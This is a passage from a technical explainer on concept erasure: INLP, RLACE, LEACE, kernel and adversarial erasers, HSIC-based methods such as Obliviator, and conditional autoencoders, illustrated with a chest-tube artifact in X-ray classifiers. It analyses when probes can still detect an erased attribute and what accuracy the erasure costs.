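| Tube | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| No tube | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tube | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| No tube | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

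The second unit minus the first separates the two groups perfectly, so INLP first deletes the direction (−1, 1). Images with a tube then average 0.5 in each unit and images without one average −0.5, so a linear probe can still beat the baseline. The second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes everything the layer encoded about the patient. Deleting only the second unit would have kept linear probes from beating the baseline, because the mean representations with and without a tube differ only in that unit.

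P-ClArC uses the direction found by a linear support vector machine, so it is equivalent to a single round of INLP plus a constant shift. In this example, it would leave the tube detectable. Delzer and Bender instead use the difference between the two means. Projecting out that direction once hides the tube from linear probes, at least among images of the one class the engineer used to estimate the direction.

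*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested the same idea on word vectors. One projection along the mean difference guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less. However, INLP did better on a standard test of biased word associations, and word-similarity scores improved after it.

### Erasure as a game

INLP looks for the classifier that predicts the artifact best and then deletes that classifier's direction, which need not be the deletion that hurts prediction most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimise the deletion directly. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection *P* that deletes *k* directions:

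$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(t_i,\;g(\theta^\top P r_i)\big).$$

Here *rᵢ* is the representation of image *i*, *tᵢ* its label, *g* the function that turns a score into a prediction, and ℓ the loss. The predictor lowers the loss and the projection raises it. The engineer picks the smallest *k* that makes the loss as high as possible.

For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to project out the covariance between the representation and the label. This is a single direction when the label is a single number. INLP instead projects out the weights of the best regressor, which generally point in a different direction, as in the table. For classification, there is no exact solution, and the set of projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches the larger set of all mixtures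 of projections, alternating between updates to the predictor and the projection.

### When no linear probe can win

The LEACE paper shows what must be true of a representation for linear probes to fail, which is the question behind both methods. It defines linear guardedness slightly differently from the ε version, requiring that no linear probe do better than the best constant prediction on any loss that is convex in the probe's score. It proves that a representation linearly guards the tube exactly when the mean representation is the same with and without a tube. For an artifact with several classes, all the class means must be equal.

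Half of the proof extends the averaging argument for the four clusters to any representation. Since the loss is convex, a linear probe's loss is at least as high as it would be if every image received its group's average score. That average depends only on the group's mean representation, so if the two means are equal, both groups have the same average score and the probe can do no better than a constant.

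For the other half, start from the baseline probe, which has zero weights and predicts the overall tube rate *p* for every image. Write *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ for the two means. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

up to a constant that depends on the unit. If the means differ, moving the weights slightly towards *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ lowers the loss, so the baseline was not the best linear probe.

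It follows that an eraser of the form *Pr* + *b* guards the tube linearly exactly when *P* sends *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ to zero. Many matrices do this, including one that sends everything to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$h(r)=r-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(r-\mu).$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean. *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the representations until every direction in which they vary has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Π projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no artifact and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, with *d* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, the formula simplifies to

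$$h(r)=r-\frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d.$$

LEACE therefore moves each representation along the mean difference *d*, by an amount set by the best linear regressor, whose direction is Σ⁻¹*d*. In the four-point example, that regressor is the second unit minus the first, which equals 1 with a tube and −1 without. LEACE subtracts this value from the second unit. The squared change is half that of an ordinary projection, because LEACE uses the first unit to work out what should remain in the second.

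On BERT representations of short biographies, LEACE was the only one of three methods to bring a linear gender classifier down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. The same theorem applies to erasers with other goals. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, which also guards against linear probes but uses an edit that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

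If the true label of every image is available, even at test time, regressing the representations on the label and keeping the residuals removes all covariance with the label while changing the representations as little as possible. *LEACE* calls this Oracle LEACE. Steier did essentially this with the composition of molecules.

### Guarded, and 75% accurate

The four clusters have equal means, so LEACE returns every representation unchanged, and an engineer could truthfully report that the layer guards the tube against linear probes at every tolerance above zero.

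That claim can mislead even about linear probes. Suppose a probe predicts "tube" whenever the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is positive. The score is 1 at (1, 1), −3 at (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two points. The probe is wrong only about the images at (−1, −1), so its accuracy is 75% against a baseline of 50%. Yet its log loss is 1.44 bits, worse than the baseline of 1 bit, because it gives the correct label a very low probability at (−1, −1). Multiplying the scores by 0.1 lowers the loss to 1.005 bits, still above the baseline, without changing any predictions.

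This happens because a linear probe's confidence has to grow with distance from its boundary, and the misclassified cluster is the farthest away. An MLP could learn the same boundary but assign one fixed probability to each side. For a family that can do this, a small V-information also limits accuracy. With balanced labels, 0.01 bits allows an accuracy of at most about 56%.

There is no comparable limit for linear probes. Suppose one unit is 0 for every image without a tube. Among images with one, it is 1 for 99 in every 100 and −99 for the other. Both means are 0, so the unit guards the tube perfectly by LEACE's definition. If half the images have a tube, a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 99.5% of them correctly. The unit is contrived, but a few outliers in real activations could pull the means together in the same way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also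 have a useful AUC when the means are equal. In this example, the unit correctly ranks 99% of pairs of one image with a tube and one without.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* therefore gives a definition based on accuracy as well. It replaces log loss with the share of correct answers and measures how far the best probe in the family beats the best constant guess:

$$I^{A}_V(R\to T)=\sup_{q\in V}\mathrm{acc}(q\text{ with }R)-\sup_{q\in V}\mathrm{acc}(q\text{ without }R).$$

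An eraser ε-guards the tube in this sense if the difference is below ε. The four clusters are guarded in log loss at any tolerance, but their difference is 0.25, so they are unguarded in accuracy at any tolerance up to 0.25. The paper motivates the definition with a probe that gives every correct label a probability just above one half, so it is always right but barely beats the baseline's log loss. This example is less convincing for ordinary linear probes, since scaling up the weights would make the probe confident and bring its loss close to zero. With the four clusters, no choice of weights brings the log loss below the baseline's.

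*LEACE* proves that equal means are equivalent to several conditions, including one called statistical parity. Despite its name, this condition only requires linear classifiers to have the same average score in both groups. In the outlier example, the average scores are equal, yet the thresholded answers differ for 99% of the images with a tube.

### What the next layer can do

V-information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so computing on a representation can increase its V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which lets a language classifier use its contents.

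In the four-cluster example, a single ordinary layer can make the tubes linearly detectable. A linear probe gains 0 bits from the representation before the layer, but if the layer applies the small MLP's two max functions, a linear probe on its output detects every tube. The layer has no access to the label and adds no mutual information. It computes nonlinear features that a linear probe cannot compute itself, so a guarantee against linear probes at one layer need not hold at the next.

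The inequality still holds when the family absorbs the computation. A family *V* absorbs a step *f* if, for every probe *q* in *V*, the rule "apply *f*, then *q*" is also in *V*. Such a family can already reach, before the step, any loss it can reach after it. Linear probes absorb linear steps, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, but they don't absorb the max function. MLPs of unlimited size absorb any layer of a neural network, but MLPs of limited size may not.

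A related difficulty arises when erasing a concept from every layer of a network. Fitting all the erasers on the original network and then applying them together may fail, because each eraser changes the activations that reach later layers. "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" instead fits the erasers one layer at a time, running the edited activations forward before fitting the next. Erasing part-of-speech information this way from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. The model seems to rely heavily on part-of-speech information in linear form, although some of the increase may come from damage to other features.

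### Two possible answers

Linear erasure is most attractive at the last hidden layer because only one linear step separates it from the answer. Ravfogel and colleagues argued in 2020 that if the representations entering this step are linearly guarded, the final classifier can't use the protected attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* finds that this argument holds only in part.

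The paper first considers a classifier with two possible answers, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". It proves that if the eraser ε-guards the tube, a probe given only the classifier's answers gains less than ε bits about the tube. The theorem also requires that the artifact have two values and that the probes be what the paper calls discretised log-linear models. Such a probe draws a flat boundary and reports a probability of δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other, however far an image lies from the boundary.

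The proof uses the absorption argument again. A probe that sees only the classifier's answer can give just two probabilities, one for "pneumothorax" and one for "no pneumothorax". Because the classifier's boundary is linear, applying the probe to its answer amounts to a discretised linear probe on the representation. If that probe could detect the tube, the family would already contain a probe that detects the tube from the representation, which contradicts the assumption.

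The restriction to discretised probes matters a great deal. With balanced labels and δ above one half, the V-information of this family works out as

$$\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\,\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

where *a* is the accuracy of the best linear threshold. The theorem's premise is therefore really about accuracy. In the four clusters *a* is 75%, so with δ = 0.75 the family finds 0.40 bits and the premise fails, even though LEACE's condition holds perfectly. The conclusion fails too. A classifier that answers "pneumothorax" only in the corner at (1, 1) does so for half of the images with a tube and for none of the others. Its answers carry 0.31 bits about the tube, although ordinary linear probes gain nothing from the representation it reads. An engineer who relies on the theorem has to check linear accuracy, because a log loss at the baseline doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

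A companion result is stated in terms of accuracy and is easier to apply. Suppose half the images have a tube and no linear probe beats 50% by ε or more. Then the rates at which a linear classifier gives each answer to images with and without a tube differ by at most 4ε, summed over the two answers. With ε = 0.01, the share of X-rays that any linear classifier flags as pneumothorax can differ by at most 2 percentage points between the two groups. This holds even if tubes are much more common among pneumothorax patients, as long as half of all images have a tube. The corner classifier reaches the limit exactly, with a sum of 1 and an ε of 0.25.

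### Four or more possible answers

With more than two answers, the protection can disappear entirely. A classifier with *K* answers computes one linear score per answer, then usually applies the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. The scores are linear in the representation, so no linear probe can find the tube in them either. But applying the softmax and choosing the highest score are both nonlinear steps, so the protection may not carry over to the probabilities or the chosen answer.

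The paper's construction fits the four clusters. Give a classifier four answers, with these weights for some positive number α:

| Answer | Weights | Cluster that receives it | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α(1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |
| 2 | α(−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | no |
| 3 | α(−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | yes |
| 4 | α(1, −1) | (1, −1) | no |

At (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so answer 1 has the highest score. With α = 3 it gets a probability of 99.5%. Each cluster gets a different answer, and a second linear model that receives only the answer can learn that 1 and 3 mean "tube". Together the two models identify every tube, even though the first predicted nothing about tubes and the second never received the representation.

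The general theorem assumes that flat boundaries divide the space into regions, and that either all or none of the images in each region have the artifact. If the artifact is balanced, then no matter how strict the linear guard is, some classifier with enough possible answers reveals as close to 1 bit about the artifact as one likes. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, not that ordinary training on diagnoses would produce it.

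The paper's experiments test both halves of the theory on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The researchers represented each biography as a BERT vector and used RLACE to guard gender, after which linear models predicted gender at most 2% above the majority baseline. They then trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, for 15 randomly chosen pairs, and the predicted professions revealed little about gender. Classifiers trained specifically to help a second model guess gender revealed more, though less than the original representations did. The researchers take this as a sign that RLACE's protection didn't carry over perfectly to new biographies.

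The specially designed kind of classifier was trained with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers, and was the only kind trained with more than two. With 4 to 8 answers, gender could be recovered almost completely. The answers were arbitrary categories, unrelated to professions, that training had made useful for guessing gender. The two models stacked together are in effect a small neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, so the result agrees with the MLP that recovered gender after INLP. It shows that a little nonlinearity is enough to undo a linear guard, but not how much an ordinary classifier for 28 professions would reveal.

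*LEACE* measured, on the same kind of biographies, the gap between genders in how often a profession classifier recognised members of a profession. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so ordinary training undid most of the reduction even though nobody was trying to recover gender. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since equal means over all biographies don't imply equal means within each profession.

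### On the sample and beyond it

Every definition so far concerns a population of images, but engineers have only a sample. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* calls an eraser empirically guarding if the V-information, computed with the sample treated as the whole population, is below ε. An eraser can be guarding on the sample but not on the population, or on the population but not on the sample.

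A linear probe tends to overstate how well the eraser worked if it is trained on the same images used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the two means exactly equal on those images, so by the theorem the best linear probe on them has zero weights and is the same as the baseline. It will then also score at the baseline on a separate test set, whatever the eraser left behind. Training the probe on images not used to fit the eraser avoids this.

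LEACE can leave a detectable difference between groups because it is fitted to a sample. Suppose a layer has 512 units, and the engineer fits LEACE on 10,000 images, half with a tube. Suppose also that each group follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. The estimated mean of each group is slightly off in every direction, so removing the estimated difference between the means leaves a small true difference. Over all 512 directions, this adds up to about 0.45 standard deviations. The best linear probe for the population would then be right about 59% of the time, and an engineer with enough new images could find it. If LEACE were fitted on 100,000 images, the probe's accuracy would fall to about 53%, and with a million images it would fall to about 51%.

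With a large MLP, the V-information computed on the sample can instead be too high. If the 10,000 representations are all different, a big enough MLP can memorise their labels, so the V-information is close to its maximum even if the eraser removed the artifact completely. Few erasers could pass this test without giving different images the same representation. The biographies experiment avoided the problem by scoring the probes on held-out data.

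Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the two quantities. If every log probability that the family can produce lies between −*B* and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

$$\big|I_V-\hat I_V\big|\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *Î_V* is the value on a sample of *n* images and δ is now a chosen error rate. ℜ*ₙ* is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise on *n* examples. It is larger for MLPs than for small linear families, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is a real advantage over mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for representations with many units.

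In practice the bound is loose. If a probe's probabilities stay between 0.7% and 99.3%, *B* is about 7.2 bits. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.35 bits, about a third of the uncertainty in a balanced label. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 12.5 million images. The bound also assumes that the images are independent of the representation being measured, so the images used to fit the eraser don't qualify. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* leaves precise guarantees for guardedness on a finite sample to future work. Until then, a tolerance of 0.01 bits in a removal claim is an estimate from held-out images, subject to sampling error.

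## Can an artifact be hidden from nonlinear probes, and at what cost?

Hiding an artifact from linear probes takes one simple edit that makes the two group means equal. To hide it from MLPs of every size, an eraser has to make the representation independent of the artifact, so that images with and without a tube have the same distribution. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, but many of the resulting erasers hid the artifact from one kind of probe and not from another.

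### Training against a probe

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried the most direct method, training the network against a probe. They trained a small network on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. The attribute they wanted to remove was the tweet author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. While the network learned its task, an adversary, an MLP with one hidden layer, learned to predict the attribute from the network's representation. A gradient-reversal layer between them passed the representation to the adversary unchanged but reversed the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the network learned to make the attribute harder for the adversary to predict.

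After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% on race, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new MLP with the same architecture on the same data. The new MLP scored 56.0%. For the other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary also scored near 50% and a fresh probe scored well above it.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training (%) | Fresh probe, with adversary (%) | Task accuracy, without / with adversary (%) |
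|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

The fresh probe probably outperformed the adversary because it trained on representations that had stopped changing, while the adversary trained on representations that kept changing. At any point in the adversarial training, the network only had to store race in a form that the adversary's current weights did not detect. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh probes also recovered the attributes from the tweets used in the adversarial training, with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy on a held-out tenth of them. On 166,000 new tweets, the race probe did slightly better than before, with 59.7% accuracy.

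Strengthening the adversary helped little. On race and sentiment, widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 brought no improvement. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's score from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its task.

The 56% average understates how much some tweets leaked. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the training with ten random seeds and looked for tweets on which at least nine of the ten fresh probes agreed. They found 946 in a development set of 10,000, and the probes were right about 776 of these, or 82%. These tweets tended to contain rarer words, which the network may have seen too few times to learn to hide. An X-ray network could similarly hide the common kinds of drain and still reveal an unusual one.

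### Erasing inside a kernel's feature space

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, kept the game behind RLACE, in which a linear predictor plays against a projection, and moved it into the feature space of a kernel. A kernel's similarity score equals an ordinary dot product between two longer vectors of features. For two units, the polynomial kernel (*x*·*y* + 1)² corresponds to six features:

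$$x_1^2,\quad x_2^2,\quad \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\quad \sqrt2\,x_1,\quad \sqrt2\,x_2,\quad 1.$$

A flat boundary in the space of the six features corresponds to a curved boundary in the plane of the original two units. In the layer with four clusters, where an image has a tube when its two coordinates have the same sign, the product feature separates the two groups perfectly, and the other five features have the same average in both groups. An eraser can delete the product feature, after which no linear probe on the six features does better than the baseline.

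The network's next layer takes two activations, so the eraser has to find a pair whose features match what remains after the deletion. The image at (1, 1) should now have *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₁*x*₂ = 0, which is impossible. Ravfogel and colleagues train an MLP to come as close as it can, with an extra penalty on anything that remains along the deleted direction. At the exact minimum of their objective, (1, 1) moves to about (0.69, 0.69) and the other three clusters move inwards by the same amount. No activation changes sign, so a small MLP still detects every tube.

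The researchers tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy with every kernel they tried. After erasure, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser scored 59% for the polynomial kernel, 69% for RBF and 75% for the Laplace kernel, a relative of RBF. But a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97% after every version of the eraser. Combining several kernels in one eraser did not help.

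Guarding one feature space fails for two reasons besides the difficulty of returning to the original units. A different kernel computes different features, and the artifact may still be readable in those after the deletion. The guard also stops only linear probes, so a nonlinear function of the guarded features may still detect the artifact, just as a nonlinear layer can undo linear erasure in the original units.

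With the RBF kernel, the eraser lowered the accuracy of predicting professions from BERT vectors of biographies from 76.9% to 74.2%. This small drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much gender information the eraser removed. It may not have removed much, since the MLP still predicted gender from word vectors with 97% accuracy after erasure.

### A measure that is zero only under independence

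Several later erasers minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence, instead of training against a particular classifier. If a representation and a label are independent, every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other. HSIC sums the squared covariances over a set of paired functions defined by two kernels, one for representations and one for labels. With characteristic kernels, such as the RBF kernel, the sum is zero only if the two variables are independent. The linear kernel is not characteristic because it detects only differences between class means.

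For a sample of *n* images, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where *K* holds the similarity of every pair of representations, *L* the similarity of every pair of labels, and *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages. Suppose that half the images have a tube and that *L* is 1 for two images with the same label and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to a quarter of the difference between two averages, the similarity of pairs with the same label and the similarity of pairs with different labels.

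With a suitable width, an RBF kernel gives neighbouring corners in the four clusters a similarity of 0.5 and opposite corners 0.25. Images with the same label lie in the same corner or in opposite ones, so their average similarity is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Images with different labels lie in neighbouring corners, so their similarity is 0.5. HSIC is a quarter of the difference between these averages, or about 0.031. With a linear kernel both averages are zero, and so is HSIC.

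A small HSIC is much weaker evidence of removal than an HSIC of zero. Dividing every activation by ten, with the same kernel width, lowers the HSIC of the four clusters from 0.031 to about 0.000006, but the artifact is as detectable as before because a probe can multiply by ten. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves more generally that the same HSIC can correspond to different amounts of mutual information. Erasers that minimise HSIC therefore have to rescale their representations, for instance to a fixed length, so that the optimiser cannot lower HSIC just by shrinking them.

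### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* introduced an eraser built on HSIC. It works in rounds. In each, an encoder with one hidden layer turns the current representation *Rᵢ* into a new one, *Z*, by minimising

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,T)-\tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)-\tau_r\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,R)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,R_i).$$

*T* is the artifact, *Y* is the task label, *R* is the original representation, and the weights τ set how much each kind of preservation counts. Without task labels, the engineer drops the *Y* term and relies on the other two. The next step is to find, among the functions of *Z* that have zero covariance with the artifact, those that covary most strongly with what the eraser should preserve. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

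The researchers said they worked gradually because the terms in the objective compete, and an encoder that optimises them all at once tends to reach a poor compromise. They also found that a single encoder never reached full erasure in their tests, even with four hidden layers. Its scores fell at first and then oscillated.

They trained ten probes on each erased representation and reported the highest accuracy. Three were MLPs with two hidden layers of 128 units and different random seeds, and seven were support vector machines with an RBF kernel and different settings. The highest accuracy fell roughly to the majority baseline for gender in biographies and for race in two sets of tweets.

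Competing erasers did not get that far, and the best remained 12 to 14 points above the baseline on fine-tuned BERT and 8 to 12 points above it on ordinary BERT. Two of them, FaRM and KRaM, train a transformation to spread apart the representations of examples that share an artifact label. KRaM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, does this with a kernel. On GPT-2 representations, FaRM and KRaM also lost almost everything about the person's profession.

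According to the researchers, earlier papers may have missed some of this leakage because their attacker was the default MLP from a standard software library.

The four-layer encoder described earlier came from the tests of a single encoder. MLP probes could not find gender in its output until the researchers reduced the output's dimension with Obliviator's own second step, even though that step keeps only functions with no covariance with gender. They report that reducing the dimension before probing often strengthened the attack. This takes little extra work, so an engineer testing any nonlinear eraser has good reason to try it.

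Most of Obliviator's running time went to removing the last few points of gender-prediction accuracy. On BERT representations of biographies, without profession labels, it took about 22 seconds to lower accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to the baseline of 53.7%.

The researchers also infer that the two groups now overlap because, as erasure proceeded, an MLP with five hidden layers became unable to fit even its own training labels. This would be strong evidence if training were reliable, but the training difficulty that made the earlier MLP probes fail could also explain this result.

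### An autoencoder that receives the artifact separately

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, keeps HSIC for removal but changes how the eraser preserves everything else. An encoder turns the representation *R* into a code *Z*, and a decoder tries to reconstruct *R* from *Z* and the artifact label *T*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(*Z*, *T*). Because the decoder gets *T* separately, *Z* can drop the information about *T* without making the reconstruction worse.

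The researchers justify reconstruction with a short derivation. If *Z* is independent of *T*, then

$$I(R;Z)=I(R;Z\mid T)=H(R\mid T)-H(R\mid Z,T).$$

The first equality holds because *Z* is computed from *R* alone and is independent of *T*. In the last expression, the eraser can change only *H*(*R* | *Z*, *T*), the uncertainty about the representation given the code and the label. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so a code that is independent of the artifact and allows this contains as much information about *R* as any independent code can.

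The theory assumes that every representation comes from two independent sources, the artifact and the remaining content. Chest tubes violate this assumption because a collapsed lung is part of the remaining content and makes a tube more likely. In a simulation of such violations, an artifact with four values depended to an adjustable degree on one of three content variables. A probe on the code stayed at the chance level of 25% throughout. The two unrelated variables remained almost fully recoverable, but information about the third declined gradually as its link to the artifact grew stronger. In the X-rays, the code would similarly lose some of the evidence of a collapsed lung.

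Even when the sources are independent, the guarantee doesn't ensure that a classifier can use the code. Suppose a layer records only the diagnosis and the tube, each present in half the images and independent of the other. Let the code be 1 if both are present or both absent, and 0 otherwise. The code is independent of the tube, and a decoder that has the tube label can work out the diagnosis, so both conditions hold. But the code alone gives no information about the diagnosis. The researchers rule out scrambled codes like this with a further assumption, which in the discrete case holds if no two contents are equally probable. They make this assumption only for a separate result, on converting a representation from one value of the artifact to another.

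The theory also does not show that training produces an independent code. The removal half of the guarantee amounts to the claim that an independent code does not reveal the artifact, which is true by definition. The paper acknowledges that its theorems describe codes that meet the conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce one.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. These are the results for BERT biographies, where gender is the artifact and the task is to predict one of 28 professions:

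| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99 | 80.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56 | about 74 |

The gender scores come from the researchers' five-layer MLP. On the autoencoder's code, their four-layer MLP scored 55.6%, the RBF-kernel classifier 54.3% and k-nearest neighbours 56.8%, against a majority rate of 53.7%. None of these probes scored much above that rate, although none of the reported attacks reduced the dimension of the 512-unit code first.

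This comparison calls for some caution. The researchers trained each eraser five times and report the run with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage, whereas Obliviator's developers say they reported their worst run. The scores for Obliviator also come from a competitor's rerun. On representations from the language model DeepSeek, Obliviator's developers describe only a mild loss of profession accuracy when they used profession labels. In the rerun, accuracy was roughly 50% to 70% for Obliviator's two versions, compared with 84.8% for a probe on the unedited representations. The 13-point gap on BERT is probably too large for seed selection alone to explain, but it needs independent replication.

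### What the lost accuracy shows

Every eraser in the table lost some profession accuracy. The lost information may overlap with gender, in which case any eraser would have to remove it, or the eraser may have destroyed unrelated information by accident. The autoencoder lost about 6.5 points at the same measured leakage as Obliviator. If the gender scores are right, no more than about 6.5 points of the loss were unavoidable, and Obliviator lost at least about 13 points more than it had to.

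But the gender scores may understate how much gender information remains. A representation that hides gender from the probes without removing it would also combine high profession accuracy with low measured leakage. High task accuracy after erasure is therefore encouraging only to the extent that the probes were strong.

When the artifact correlates with the task, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose half the X-rays show pneumothorax, and a tube appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. A classifier whose answers are independent of the tube must answer "pneumothorax" for the same share *p* of images with and without one. It is then wrong on at least |0.8 − *p*| of the images with a tube and |*p* − 0.2| of the rest. The two groups are the same size, so its overall error is at least 30%, and its accuracy on this archive is at most 70% whichever eraser is used.

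*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports an experiment on sets of tweets built so that the writer's race was linked to sentiment to varying degrees. At a skew of 80%, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The experiment erased race without using sentiment labels.

| Skew | Sentiment accuracy before erasure (%) | With race accuracy down to 65% | With race accuracy down to 55% |
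|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment were not linked, erasing race lowered accuracy by less than one point. At a skew of 80%, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. The researchers attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly race and the representation depend on each other. The limit on accuracy suggests a simpler reason for at least part of the loss, which is that sentiment itself reveals race in the skewed data. An archive in which tubes mostly appear on images with pneumothorax resembles the bottom row.

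The Obliviator paper found that erasure removed less useful information from the representations of more capable language models, and concluded that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. Both can contribute, because a better network may store gender and profession more separately but cannot change how often women and men hold each profession in the data.

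### When every attack fails

A probe can fail to detect an artifact even when the representation determines it exactly. The Obliviator paper points out that an eraser can shuffle examples from the two groups together in a way that someone may still be able to reverse. The artifact is removed only if the two groups' representations have the same distribution.

Suppose a layer has one unit whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 1,000 equal bands. Only the images in odd-numbered bands have a tube. The unit determines the label, but a probe has to learn 999 class boundaries. A one-nearest-neighbour probe is right about 50% of the time with 100 stored images, 62% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. HSIC does worse, because its true value is only about 0.00000025 with an RBF kernel as wide as the median distance between images, a common choice. On 10,000 images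 with random labels, the estimate would average about 0.00002. Minimising HSIC would therefore give an optimiser almost no signal to change this layer.

Invertible edits can also weaken a probe without removing any information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests several methods that shift a language model's activations on toxic text towards those on non-toxic text, including MiMiC, which matches the mean and covariance of the two groups. Probes trained on MiMiC's output detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. When the researchers undid the edit with its exact inverse and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited activations. Undoing an invertible map cannot add information about toxicity, so the first probes must have missed some that was still there. The same attack is worth running on any eraser that has an inverse.

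Simai and his co-authors also tested directly whether the code was independent of the race label in the tweets. They computed HSIC between the two on held-out data, then recomputed it after each of 500 random shuffles of the labels. They rejected independence if the real value was larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They ran this test on 20 separate subsamples of each size, so if the code and label were independent, about one test in 20 would reject by chance.

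| Held-out tweets per subsample | Unedited BERT | Code, mention task | Code, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The sentiment results matter most for anyone who relies on probes, because all three additional probe families scored within one point of the majority baseline on that dataset even though the code still depended on race. The remaining dependence was small, as HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 on the sentiment data and 84 on the mention data. But the test rejected independence more often with every increase in sample size, which would happen under weak dependence but not under true independence.

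A failed attack therefore only bounds how much a probe of that kind can extract from that many examples, and more data can overturn the result. In the mention data, the test usually detected the dependence with 5,000 tweets per subsample but never with 1,000. Even these samples are large by the standards of medical imaging. An engineer with 300 hand-labelled images of drains would very probably have detected no dependence in any test.

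## When a probe finds the artifact, is it reading the artifact or something correlated with it?

A probe that still detects the tube after erasure may be responding to the pneumothorax, because the two are correlated. For example, in a set of 200 X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax, a tube might appear in 80% of the positive images and 10% of the negative ones.

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
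| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 100 |
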